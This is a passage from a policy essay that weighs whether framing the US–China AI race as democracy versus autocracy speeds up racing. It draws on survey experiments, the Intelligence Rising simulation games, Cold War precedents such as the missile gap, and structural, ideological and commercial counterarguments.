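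The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may be the closest precedent, since the same chemicals can be used to make pesticides and nerve gas. Its inspectors regularly visit commercial plants. The convention also allows surprise "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no member has ever used them. A treaty's strongest powers may be of little use if governments think using them is too provocative.

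US–Soviet arms control also had to cover private companies. Hercules, the company that owned the missile plant in Utah, had to accept Soviet inspectors at its gate because the American government had signed a treaty. But Hercules built missiles only when the government ordered them, whereas OpenAI and Alibaba have millions of customers and would keep improving their models even if both countries' militaries lost interest. A treaty on AI would therefore have to restrain commercial rivalry within each country as well as rivalry between the two, and each government would need domestic laws strong enough to make its own companies comply.

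*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that the United States might not need a treaty for a while. If export controls held and laboratories protected their models extremely well, Washington could control the most advanced AI through domestic rules. This approach is close to Amodei's plan and has the advantage of not requiring inspections of Chinese data centres. It would stop working once Chinese laboratories could build equally dangerous systems.

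Governments that put off work on verification may start too late. The Soviet Union rejected Dwight Eisenhower's proposal for mutual inspection from the air in 1955, as Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records, and American inspectors did not arrive at Votkinsk until 33 years later. Governments may have much less time to arrange inspections for AI. But engineers can design and test tamper-proof chips before anyone agrees on a treaty, and American and Chinese engineers could try to break each other's designs even while their governments call each other threats.

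## Experiments on whether framing changes choices

A survey experiment can separate the effect of words from the effect of surrounding events, which historians cannot do for a Cold War president's words. Researchers write several versions of a text, randomly assign each participant one version to read, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. If the groups are large enough, they differ only in what they have read, so a clear difference in their answers comes from the text.

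### One bomb, two governments

The best-known experiment on how people react to a rival's political system is about nuclear weapons, not AI. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked Americans and Britons about an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, but the description was otherwise the same. Among both Americans and Britons, support for a military strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was a democracy.

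The label worked mainly by changing how threatening the country seemed and how wrong an attack on it seemed. People didn't think a strike on a democracy would cost more or be more likely to fail. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because people were randomly assigned to read the word "democracy" but not to feel threatened.

The experiment supports one premise of the critics' argument, that people see more danger in the same weapon when an autocracy holds it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. It also tests something slightly different from framing, because the respondents learned a new fact about a country they knew nothing else about. Americans already know that China is not a democracy, so a politician who keeps saying so is emphasizing a known fact, which probably has a smaller effect than telling people something new.

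Researchers also dispute what the word "democracy" conveys. In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argue that it leads Americans to picture a mostly white population, and that this explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. They tested the idea by telling some respondents the race of the other country's people as well as its form of government. Tomz and Weeks have published a response. If Rathbun and colleagues are right, the original experiment is a poor guide to China, because Americans already have an idea of the race of China's people and the label wouldn't change it.

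*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, based on a large survey experiment in China, found that Chinese respondents show much the same reluctance to use force against democracies as Western ones. This fits poorly with the theory that ideological distance breeds fear, which implies that people living under an autocracy should find democracies more alarming than other autocracies. But the theory is about leaders, and China's leaders have much more to lose than ordinary citizens if democratic ideas spread.

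The Chinese result may also depend on what else people know. In an experiment in Brazil and China, approval by the United Nations affected support for using force more than the target's political system did. Once the researchers took that approval into account, Chinese respondents did not appear to distinguish between democracies and other countries.

### Four texts about an AI arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment on AI. In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them, and they registered their plan of analysis in advance. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one further text:

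- The nationalist text argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo by an American security official, who wrote that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it on course to get there first.
- The war-risk text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could neither understand nor control. It quoted Elon Musk's remark that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
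- The common-humanity text gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and also that researchers could create it for the good of the world.

Respondents then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. The shares below are sums of the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

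| Text | People | More military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49.4% / 13.8% | 48.5% / 15.7% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% / 17.0% | 45.9% / 18.5% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% / 19.8% | 50.3% / 15.7% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% / 12.9% | 51.2% / 15.2% |

Only the war-risk text had a detectable effect, and only on military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the effect as a 27% decrease in agreement, which makes it sound bigger than it was. The share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. Excluding people who answered "I don't know", the average on the survey's scale from −2 to 2 fell by about 0.2, a fifth of the step from "somewhat agree" to "neither agree nor disagree".

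Even this small effect could be due to chance. Three texts and two questions make six comparisons with the control group. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test would still be about one in four. It is also odd that the common-humanity text had no effect, since its warning was identical to the war-risk text's. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning.

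The survey did not find that the nationalist text made people more hawkish. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of less than six points is hard to tell from chance, so the text could have had a modest effect that the survey missed. But the results make it unlikely that the text raised support for military AI by more than about five points.

The experiment did not test the democracy-versus-autocracy framing, so it gives little support to either critics or defenders of that framing. The nationalist text never mentions democracy. The control group also read about an arms race with China before answering, so the experiment can't show what people think when they haven't been told that a race is under way. It measures the effect of adding a paragraph to an existing race framing.

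Reading one paragraph is also a weak treatment, because someone who has heard for years that America must beat China is unlikely to change their mind in either direction after a minute. The results don't rule out a large effect from years of repetition, which a single survey cannot detect.

Many respondents liked both military AI and cooperation with China. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's opinions of one policy barely predicted their opinions of the other. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among people who read the war-risk text. That text may have led a few of them to see the policies as alternatives, but most people apparently saw no contradiction in arming against China while negotiating with it.

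In a separate question, respondents estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate on particular problems. The average estimate was highest for making AI systems share human values, at 48%, and lowest for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties, at 40%. The gap is not large, but it is in the direction one would expect if people think political systems matter more for some agreements than for others.

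### What Americans say about the race now

In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. Concern about a Chinese lead was also six or higher for 72% of them. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from general attitudes to China and has little to do with AI itself. If so, changing how officials talk about AI might not reduce it much.

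Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used a different question and found a lower figure, with 43% calling it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say that the United States was, though many weren't sure. The strongest American models were ahead at the time. In the enmity model, a developer that underestimates its lead takes needless risks, and voters who believe their country is losing may well accept more risk too.

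*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll that, unlike the two surveys above, asked people to consider a tradeoff. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI regulation against the possibility of losing the lead to China, and a majority preferred the regulation. This is fairly strong evidence that the standard argument against safety rules does not persuade most voters when they hear it as a direct choice. The poll doesn't show how many voters the mention of China turned against regulation. Measuring that would require a comparable group that answered a version of the question that didn't mention China.

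The poll also shows how far public opinion can be from policy. Five months after it, Donald Trump and Mike Johnson were still using China to argue against a slowdown or emergency rules. American politicians respond to voters' opinions, but also to donors, party loyalties and briefings the public never sees. An experiment on ordinary citizens can't show whether the framing changes what a senator does, let alone a Chinese minister.

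### Forty-three simulated races

Simulation games come closer to the decisions that matter, because the players act as governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, run from September 2020 to July 2024. Four teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policies and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing the others' choices. Some of these moves can stay secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

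Most sessions had between 8 and 12 players. They came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and student groups, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI or were training to. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry more than most people about AI risk.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how common different kinds of races were, but give no overall count. When research was public, technology companies almost always raced. In most games, governments raced through companies, for example by funding them or buying their services. States raced each other directly in "a large minority" of games. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced kind of AI.

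Players who knew about the dangers raced anyway. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team accepted.

The teams agreed to slow down or to build advanced AI together in only a few games, and even then some of them often cheated. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several simulated years, and then signed agreements with strict verification. Some groups did well by pausing before they reached the most advanced AI, which gave them time to check that it was safe.

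The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often required the two sides to guarantee each other's autonomy, so that both democratic and non-democratic governments could survive no matter who built the most advanced AI first. Without that guarantee, the losing side had reason to see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence and to attack. Such a guarantee is nearly the opposite of a strategy whose supporters hope autocracies will reform or fall. Players on both sides found it hard to give, and it would presumably be even harder for a president who had told voters that autocracy must not survive the age of AI.

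The facilitators also reported that players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. Of the 35 in-person sessions, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, so this finding mostly shows how Western players imagine a Chinese government and is little evidence about China itself.

The games don't isolate the effect of framing, because no group of players received a different description of the same situation. Every group started with rival American and Chinese teams and conditions for winning. The designers also built the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies usually got ahead. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they wrote up the results with one colleague, relying partly on memory. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of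 the 43 games.

Researchers could fairly easily turn the game into an experiment by giving half the groups a briefing that described AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy, and the other half a briefing that described it as a race between two countries, with the same rules for both. But they would need to run many games. If the true rates of racing were 80% with one briefing and 50% with the other, they would need about 39 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 78 is nearly twice as many games as the facilitators ran in four years.

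### An experiment on Chinese readers

The largest gap in the evidence is on whether American language makes China speed up its AI development, the claim on which the critics' argument most depends. In a survey experiment on a related subject, one team gave Chinese respondents information about political polarization in the United States and found no robust evidence that it made them favour a more assertive foreign policy. The same method could test how Chinese respondents react to the language Americans use about AI.

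Chinese participants would read a realistic announcement of a new American AI programme. Its stated purpose would vary:

1. to improve medicine and industry;
2. to make sure that America leads the world;
3. to make sure that democracies prevail over autocracies.

Half of each group would also read that the US government was tightening its limits on chip sales, and the other half that the limits were staying the same, making six versions in total. Comparing the second purpose with the third would show what the appeal to democracy adds to a national race framing, and comparing the two halves would show how much American statements matter compared with American actions.

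Participants would then say how threatening the programme seemed and whether China should spend more on advanced AI. They would also say whether Chinese laboratories should accept a safety test that delayed their next model by three months, and whether China should let foreign inspectors into its data centres if the United States did the same. The last two questions matter because the framing might weaken support for caution without increasing support for a race, as the remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai suggests.

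Researchers would need about 1,570 people per version, or roughly 9,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two versions. Participants should see similar announcements several times over a month or two, because a single text is a weak treatment. They should answer the questions again some weeks later to show whether any effect lasts.

A second, smaller study would be more valuable. It would recruit perhaps 150 Chinese AI researchers, policy scholars and former officials, the kind of people who advise the government. There are too few of them to divide into six groups, but each could judge a dozen fictional announcements that combined the same elements at random, so that researchers could compare each person's answers across announcements. The announcements would have to look plausible to people who read real ones for their work.

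Getting honest answers would be the hardest part. A Chinese professor might not want to tell a pollster that China should slow down, or that an American speech had frightened anyone, and the authorities might not allow such questions. Chinese researchers would need to run the study, with strong guarantees of anonymity. They could also ask participants to predict what their colleagues would recommend, which is a safer question and may be closer to the advice China's leaders would hear.

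## The reply that the rivalry exists however it is described

Even if an experiment showed that American language alarms Chinese readers, defenders of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing could answer that the United States and China would be rivals anyway. People who give this answer mean at least four different things:

- **Structural:** great powers compete whatever they say about each other, because nobody above them can protect them.
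- **Anti-ideological:** the rivalry is real, but talk of democracy confuses Americans about its causes.
- **Ideological:** the CCP already treats liberal democracy as a threat, so the framing describes a conflict that it did not create.
- **Commercial:** AI companies would race for profit if China did not exist.

A defender can't easily use all four replies at once, because the structural reply implies that a democratic China would behave in much the same way, and the ideological reply depends on that being false.

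### Why great powers compete

The political scientist John Mearsheimer gives the best-known structural account. *The Inevitable Rivalry* (Mearsheimer 2021) argues that a state is safest if it dominates its own region and stops other powers from dominating theirs, because no authority stands above states and a rival's intentions are hard to know. The United States achieved the first aim around 1900, then helped to defeat or contain imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. China now wants the same position in Asia, and Mearsheimer thinks its leaders would want it even if they ran a democracy.

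Much of his argument rests on China's size, which American speeches don't change. At its peak in the 1970s, the Soviet Union had slightly more people than the United States and was almost 60% as wealthy. By 2021 China had four times as many people as the United States and was about 70% as wealthy. If China has 3.7 times the American population in 2050 and half the American income per person, its economy will be about 1.8 times as large.

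If Mearsheimer is right, critics of the framing greatly overestimate how much American words contribute to Chinese fear. But he doesn't defend the framing. He thinks Americans misunderstand the rivalry because they believe their country is a noble democracy that behaves differently from authoritarian countries, and he calls it a mistake to portray China as an ideological menace.

Mearsheimer's own history of American policy towards China also gives ideas a large role. After the Cold War, four American administrations helped China grow richer, largely because they believed that trade would make it democratic and peaceful. They renewed its favourable trade terms every year, made them permanent, and let it join the World Trade Organization in 2001. Mearsheimer thinks this may have been the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. On his account, a belief about democracy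 led the world's strongest state to ignore the balance of power for a quarter of a century, so such beliefs can affect policy.

Mearsheimer could answer that the balance of power did eventually determine US policy, since Washington turned to containment in 2017. But a delay that hardly matters in a theory of great powers could matter a great deal for AI. If researchers need ten more years to learn how to control superintelligence, delaying an all-out race from 2027 to 2037 could give them that time.

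His theory also doesn't predict which technologies states will race to build. It predicts that China will want advanced technology and a stronger navy, but whether Chinese leaders spend their money on superintelligence, drones or ships depends on what they believe each can do. So far there is little sign that they have chosen superintelligence.

### How intense a rivalry becomes

The political scientist Charles Glaser also starts from the lack of a world authority but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *Will China's Rise Lead to War?*, he argues that competition is intense when the security dilemma is severe, but that states can safely show restraint when it is mild. He adds that an insecure adversary may adopt more threatening policies, which gives each side a selfish reason to make the other feel safe.

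Glaser told GW Research (2012) that it is "a grave mistake" to consider only power, because distance, water and nuclear weapons also make a country easier to defend. The United States and China are separated by an ocean and both have nuclear weapons, so he expected a fairly mild security dilemma. *Will China's Rise Lead to War?* (China-US Focus, 2011) says his optimism depends on Washington not exaggerating the risks of China's growing power. How Americans describe China therefore matters even in a theory based on geography and weapons.

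Mearsheimer is less reassured by the ocean. He points to Taiwan, the South China Sea and islands that Japan controls but China claims, where the United States and China could fight a limited war at sea. Such a war is easier to imagine than a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was, so he thinks leaders are more likely to risk it.

Glaser's optimism also rests partly on nuclear retaliation, so critics who expect superintelligence to let its owner disarm everyone else can't rely much on his argument. It is more useful to those who expect AI to be very important but not decisive.

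In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued that the lack of a world authority allows states to become enemies but does not make them do so. In his view, states learn how to regard one another from how they have treated each other in the past. British nuclear missiles, for example, could destroy American cities just as Soviet ones could, but they didn't worry Americans in the same way.

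In his later book, *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt argues that states without a world government can be enemies, rivals or friends. Four things can move them from one relationship to another: interdependence, a common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint. The danger of losing control of AI could be such a common fate. But a framing that puts the difference between political systems first makes it harder for the two countries to see what they share.

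According to a summary of *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt accepted that a single predatory state could force others to protect themselves, unless they already trusted one another enough to resist it together. People disagree about whether China is such a state. The American Spectator's *Foreign Affairs Features a Recipe for Defeat in Cold War II* quotes and rejects three professors' description of China as "a status quo power with limited global aims". Mearsheimer lists Chinese territorial claims against Taiwan, Japan, India and the states around the South China Sea. The professors and Mearsheimer could both be partly right, because a country with modest global aims can still have regional ones that alarm its neighbours.

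Fiammenghi, in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, considers Wendt's slogan true only "in a trivial sense". The competition would end if every state stopped competing, but no government can be sure that the others have stopped. Critics of the framing therefore need more than Wendt's theory, which suggests only that hostility can change over time. They need to show that American officials can reduce it within a few years by describing AI differently.

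Still, governments can choose how to respond to the same balance of power. *After the Responsible Stakeholder, What?* (2019) sets out four American strategies towards China: accommodation, balancing together with other countries, comprehensive pressure, and regime change. It rejects the first and last as unrealistic and dangerous. Van Jackson and Michael Brenes, discussing their book *The Rivalry Peril* on a Lawfare podcast, go further and describe destructive rivalry with China as America's choice.

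Opinion can also change much faster than power. The New York Review of Books cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who saw China as their greatest enemy rose from 22% to 45% in the year to March 2021, while China's power hardly changed. The pandemic probably explains much of the rise, so the poll is not evidence that political speeches cause such changes.

### The missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a good test of the structural reply, because the United States reacted to a Soviet force that didn't exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies then tried to estimate how many such missiles the Soviet Union would have.

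| Date | Source | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National Intelligence Estimate | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | National Intelligence Estimate | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |
| 1961 | Actual number | 4 |

Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted the country was in such danger. He rejected much of the advice of the Gaither committee, which in November 1957 had called for many more missiles and a huge programme of fallout shelters. But the flights were secret, so he couldn't use the photographs to reassure the public.

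John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House played this down. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. By September new satellite photographs had shown how small the Soviet force was, but the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

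The case is evidence against the idea that the balance of power determines how fast states arm. Eisenhower and his critics faced the same Soviet Union but wanted very different programmes. Some build-up would have happened anyway, since the United States was already developing these missiles before Sputnik, but the exaggeration probably affected how many it built and how quickly.

It also resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. The Soviet Union had four long-range missiles on launchers in 1961, but by the time of the 1972 SALT agreement it had about 1,600 silos built or under construction. Someone who had warned in 1958 of a huge Soviet missile force could have claimed to have been right. The American build-up was not the only cause, however, because Soviet leaders had also backed down over Cuba in 1962 and had reason to want a stronger force the next time.

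The missile scare only partly supports critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing. The most damaging words were Soviet boasts about missiles, which alarmed Americans because of what the missiles could do. By analogy, an American company that announces it will soon have superintelligence may alarm Beijing more than a senator who calls China an autocracy. Better information also did more than kinder language to end the scare.

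### Competing without the ideology

Some Americans who want to compete hard with China also want to drop the democracy-versus-autocracy framing. Elbridge Colby, who helped write the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy, and the writer Robert Kaplan made this case in 2020. They wrote that ideology "does not lie at the root of the matter" between the two countries, even if some in China's elite think it does (quoted in Hudson Institute's *American Values and Interests in Strategic Competition*). In an interview reported by Democracy Digest, Colby said that the CCP "makes it worse", but that Americans would have to worry about such a powerful country even if it were a democracy.

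Colby and Kaplan think China wants to dominate Asia for economic and strategic reasons that have little to do with Marxism. To prevent this, they say, the United States needs partners such as Vietnam, which also has a communist government. They point out that Russia gave up communism without becoming a lasting friend of the West, so a change of political system in Beijing might not end the rivalry.

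Their main warning is that if the contest is over political systems, Americans will feel obliged to transform the Chinese state, and Beijing will have more reason to take catastrophic risks to avoid losing. The National Interest's *How America Can Stop Its Rivalry With China From Spinning Into War* adds that once people see a rival as evil, they treat compromise as appeasement. These are two of the three effects that critics of AI racing attribute to the framing.

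This reply therefore gives critics much of the language they ask for but little of the policy they want. The New York Review of Books criticizes Colby for emphasizing relentless military competition and saying nothing about what international institutions could do. He has since become the Pentagon's policy chief. *Elbridge Colby and the Reordering of the Indo-Pacific* (2026) describes how the 2026 defence strategy elevates China as the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the United States measures its forces. An AI laboratory working for a government with that outlook would face much the same deadlines as one working to save democracy.

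The difference could matter more in negotiations. Colby and Kaplan say that the United States can live with a China governed by the CCP if it respects American interests. This comes close to a guarantee of survival, which the facilitators of the AI race game thought a good outcome often required. A government that held this view could still want to stay ahead in AI, but it would have no reason to demand that the other government give up power.

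### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The United States has already had a scare about losing an AI race to a democracy. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Japan was an American ally and hosted American troops. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that the United States could lose its lead in computing, and they urged a national response.

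Also in 1983, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. It wanted a vehicle that drove itself, an AI assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The agency had military reasons for the programme that had nothing to do with Japan, and its planners were also thinking about the Soviet Union. But the Japanese project helped it persuade Congress that the work was urgent.

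The rivalry also helped to loosen competition law. In 1982 American computer and chip companies formed a research consortium in response to Japan, and they worried that it might break that law. Congress reduced their legal risk with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which limited the damages that companies in registered research ventures would have to pay if they lost a competition case. This was not a safety rule, and relaxing it may have been sensible. Still, competition with Japan gave legislators a reason to relax a restriction on American companies without anyone having to call Japan an autocracy.

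Japan ended its project in the early 1990s without achieving its most ambitious aims, and DARPA's programme fell well short of its own. Americans had overestimated a rival's progress, as they had with the missile gap.

The Japanese case supports the view that framing a technology as a national race can have much of the same effect without any appeal to democracy. But the rivalry stayed far milder than the one with China. The American and Japanese governments argued over chips and signed a trade agreement in 1986, and few Americans feared that Japanese computers would help Japan conquer them. Japan's political system may have helped keep the rivalry mild, but so may its alliance with the United States and the fact that hardly anyone expected the winner in computing to dominate the loser permanently. One case is not enough to tell how much each of these mattered.

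### What the CCP told its own officials

The ideological reply is better supported than most claims about what Chinese leaders think, because some of the evidence comes from a document they didn't write for foreigners. In April 2013 the CCP's General Office sent officials a notice, now known as Document No. 9, about ideas the party considered dangerous. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a full translation.

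The General Office listed seven "false ideological trends, positions, and activities". The first was Western constitutional democracy, including general elections, independent courts and an army that belongs to the nation instead of the party. Others included universal values, civil society and Western ideas of journalism. The notice accused Western embassies, media organizations and charities in China of cultivating "anti-government forces", and warned of "Color Revolutions", the popular uprisings that had brought down governments in countries such as Georgia and Ukraine. It told officials to tighten their control of the media and the internet.

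The notice came four years before China's plan to lead the world in AI and eight years before the NSCAI called AI a values competition, so the AI framing cannot have caused the fears in the notice. American language towards China was also fairly warm at the time. In a January 2011 joint statement, quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Future of U.S.–Chinese Relations*, the United States said it "welcomes a strong, prosperous, and successful China".

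But American officials had been talking about democracy in China for decades. Mearsheimer quotes George H. W. Bush saying that trade would "help create a climate for democratic change", and George W. Bush promising that it would promote freedom. They meant this as a reason for friendship, but to CCP leaders it was a prediction that they would lose power. Document No. 9 is therefore weak evidence that American words did not contribute to the party's fear. It suggests that the aim of changing China's political system can alarm its leaders even when Americans express it politely.

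ChinaFile's editors were unsure in 2013 whether the notice represented the whole leadership or one faction, although according to its text the central leadership had approved it. Later events make it more likely that the notice represented the whole leadership. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) finds that the notice set out many of the main themes of Xi Jinping's rule. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The World According to Xi Jinping* that Xi ended an era of pragmatic, less ideological government.

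The notice is mostly about keeping power at home, and it does not mention AI. A party that fears elections in China does not necessarily want to abolish them in other countries. Some people think the party's beliefs do drive its conduct abroad. A reply to Colby and Kaplan carried by The Marathon Initiative (2020), which Colby co-founded, connects party doctrine to China's efforts to make other countries economically dependent and to reshape international bodies. If that is right, the framing describes China's foreign policy fairly accurately. If the party mainly wants to survive, the framing exaggerates the threat to democracies but is right about what the party fears.

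American talk about AI did not create the ideological conflict, though a plan such as the entente strategy could still make it worse.

### Whether softer language would gain anything

If Chinese leaders have already made up their minds about American intentions, describing AI more carefully might not reassure them. The Hudson Institute's essay quotes Aaron Friedberg, who thinks the CCP believes that the United States is hostile because of what the party is, regardless of what the party does. Foreign Affairs' *Clash of Worldviews* (2023) describes how American officials in the Biden years offered "managed competition", in which both systems could survive and avoid conflict. According to the article, CCP leaders thought this phrase hid an existential struggle and was meant to trick China into restraining itself.

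The example is an imperfect test of softer language. Biden's officials spoke of managed competition, but he also described world politics as a contest between democracy and autocracy and restricted China's access to chips, so Chinese officials had good reason to doubt the friendlier phrase. Similarly, the warm statement of 2011 left Chinese leaders wondering whether the United States still hoped to change their political system. Neither case shows how Beijing would react if American language, aims and actions were consistent.

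A change in language alone would quite possibly gain nothing from Beijing. If so, the claim that the framing makes China feel threatened would be much weaker. The critics' claims about the other two effects would be weakened less, because those effects occur largely in the United States. But dropping only the appeal to democracy might not help much there either, since the politicians who have cited China to argue against safety rules mostly warned about losing a national race.

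### The claim that China would race regardless

The structural and ideological replies both support a more specific claim, that China will race to build superintelligence whatever the United States does. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis reports that advocates of racing make this claim more often than they admit that an American project might set off a Chinese one. If China would race anyway, American restraint would only improve China's relative position. But if an American project would provoke a Chinese one, the harm from that response is a reason for the United States not to race.

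A payoff table from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows how much depends on the word "regardless". They value joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back if the United States races, and *q* the chance that it holds back if the United States does too. Then:

1. Racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
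2. Holding back is worth 3*q*.
3. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is greater than (1 + 2*p*)/3.

| Chance that China holds back if the US races (*p*) | Chance needed if the US holds back (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 33% |
| 20% | More than 47% |
| 50% | More than 67% |
| 80% | More than 87% |

If American choices have no influence on China, *p* and *q* are equal, and with these payoffs racing is better unless China is certain to hold back. Racing is worse than restraint only if restraint makes China more likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in their table, but this is true only of strict dominance.

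They do argue that it would, because an American race would change what Chinese leaders thought they had to do to avoid being dominated, and could convince them that joint restraint was impossible. They also say that the percentages in the table are only an illustration, since only the order of the payoffs matters.

They leave open the possibility that a race is far worse than they assume. If both sides racing is worth −1 instead of 1, because the chance of human extinction is worse than domination by a rival, the United States does better to hold back even if China would race regardless. Someone who thinks the danger is that high can accept everything Mearsheimer says about China and still oppose an American race.

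Language affects this calculation mainly through *q*. Beijing is more likely to respond to American restraint with its own if it believes the American restraint is real. A government that slowed its AI laboratories while promising the eventual defeat of autocracy might get little restraint in return.

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) says that the competition for AI dominance is "unavoidably already underway" and that no better feasible alternative exists. It recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as it can. But its account of the Cold War gives words and symbols a large role. It notes that Sputnik and the moon landing brought no direct military or economic benefit, yet each came to stand for the power of a political system. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that descriptions make no difference. A competition also need not be an all-out race, so its existence doesn't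 determine how fast it has to go.

### If China did not exist

Mateusz also names a motive unrelated to states, the prospect of great profits from machines that can do valuable mental work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete for customers and researchers even without China, and they would still have reasons to release a model before a competitor did.

This reply undermines the claim that the democracy-versus-autocracy framing is the main cause of haste at American laboratories. A company that cuts a safety test short because of an American competitor would probably do the same if every politician stopped talking about China.

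However, the critics' case is stronger for companies than for states. Mearsheimer argues that states can't escape their competition because there is no authority above them, but the US government could require all American companies to run the same tests and accept the same delays. A company that wanted to be careful might even welcome such a rule, since its competitors would have to follow it too. When politicians argue that any such rule would let China win, they discourage the use of the one authority that could slow the commercial race.

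But companies and legislators have other reasons to oppose such rules, so talk of a race is only one of several obstacles, and the appeal to democracy is only part of that talk.

### Which parts of the argument survive

| Reply | What it defeats | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The hope that better language would end the rivalry | The claim that words affect how fast and how dangerously states compete |
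| Anti-ideological | The hope that dropping talk of democracy would end the AI race | The claim that such talk raises the stakes and makes compromise harder |
| Ideological | The claim that the framing created the conflict between political systems | The claim that it can worsen Chinese fears or start a race to superintelligence |
| Commercial | The claim that the framing is the main cause of haste at American laboratories | The claim that it helps to block rules for all of them |

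The structural reply could completely refute the claim about Chinese fears only if beliefs and language never made a difference. The decades of engagement with China and the missile gap are both evidence against that. A weaker version of the reply still limits the claim, because much of what Beijing fears comes from American power and would remain if the language changed.

The ideological reply also narrows that claim, and it is the strongest objection to the idea that the rivalry is a self-fulfilling prophecy. The CCP was hostile to liberal democracy before Americans began to describe AI as a contest over it. But predicting a race to superintelligence could still cause one, since a government can fear elections for decades without deciding to build a superintelligent machine.

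The anti-ideological reply does little to weaken the case against the democracy-versus-autocracy framing, and even strengthens it, because Colby and Kaplan do not want a softer policy toward China. The commercial reply does not weaken the claim about safety rules, but it implies that China is a smaller part of why developers hurry. Someone who accepts both replies would expect a change of language to make agreements and common rules somewhat easier to reach, but would expect most of the pressure to build quickly to remain.
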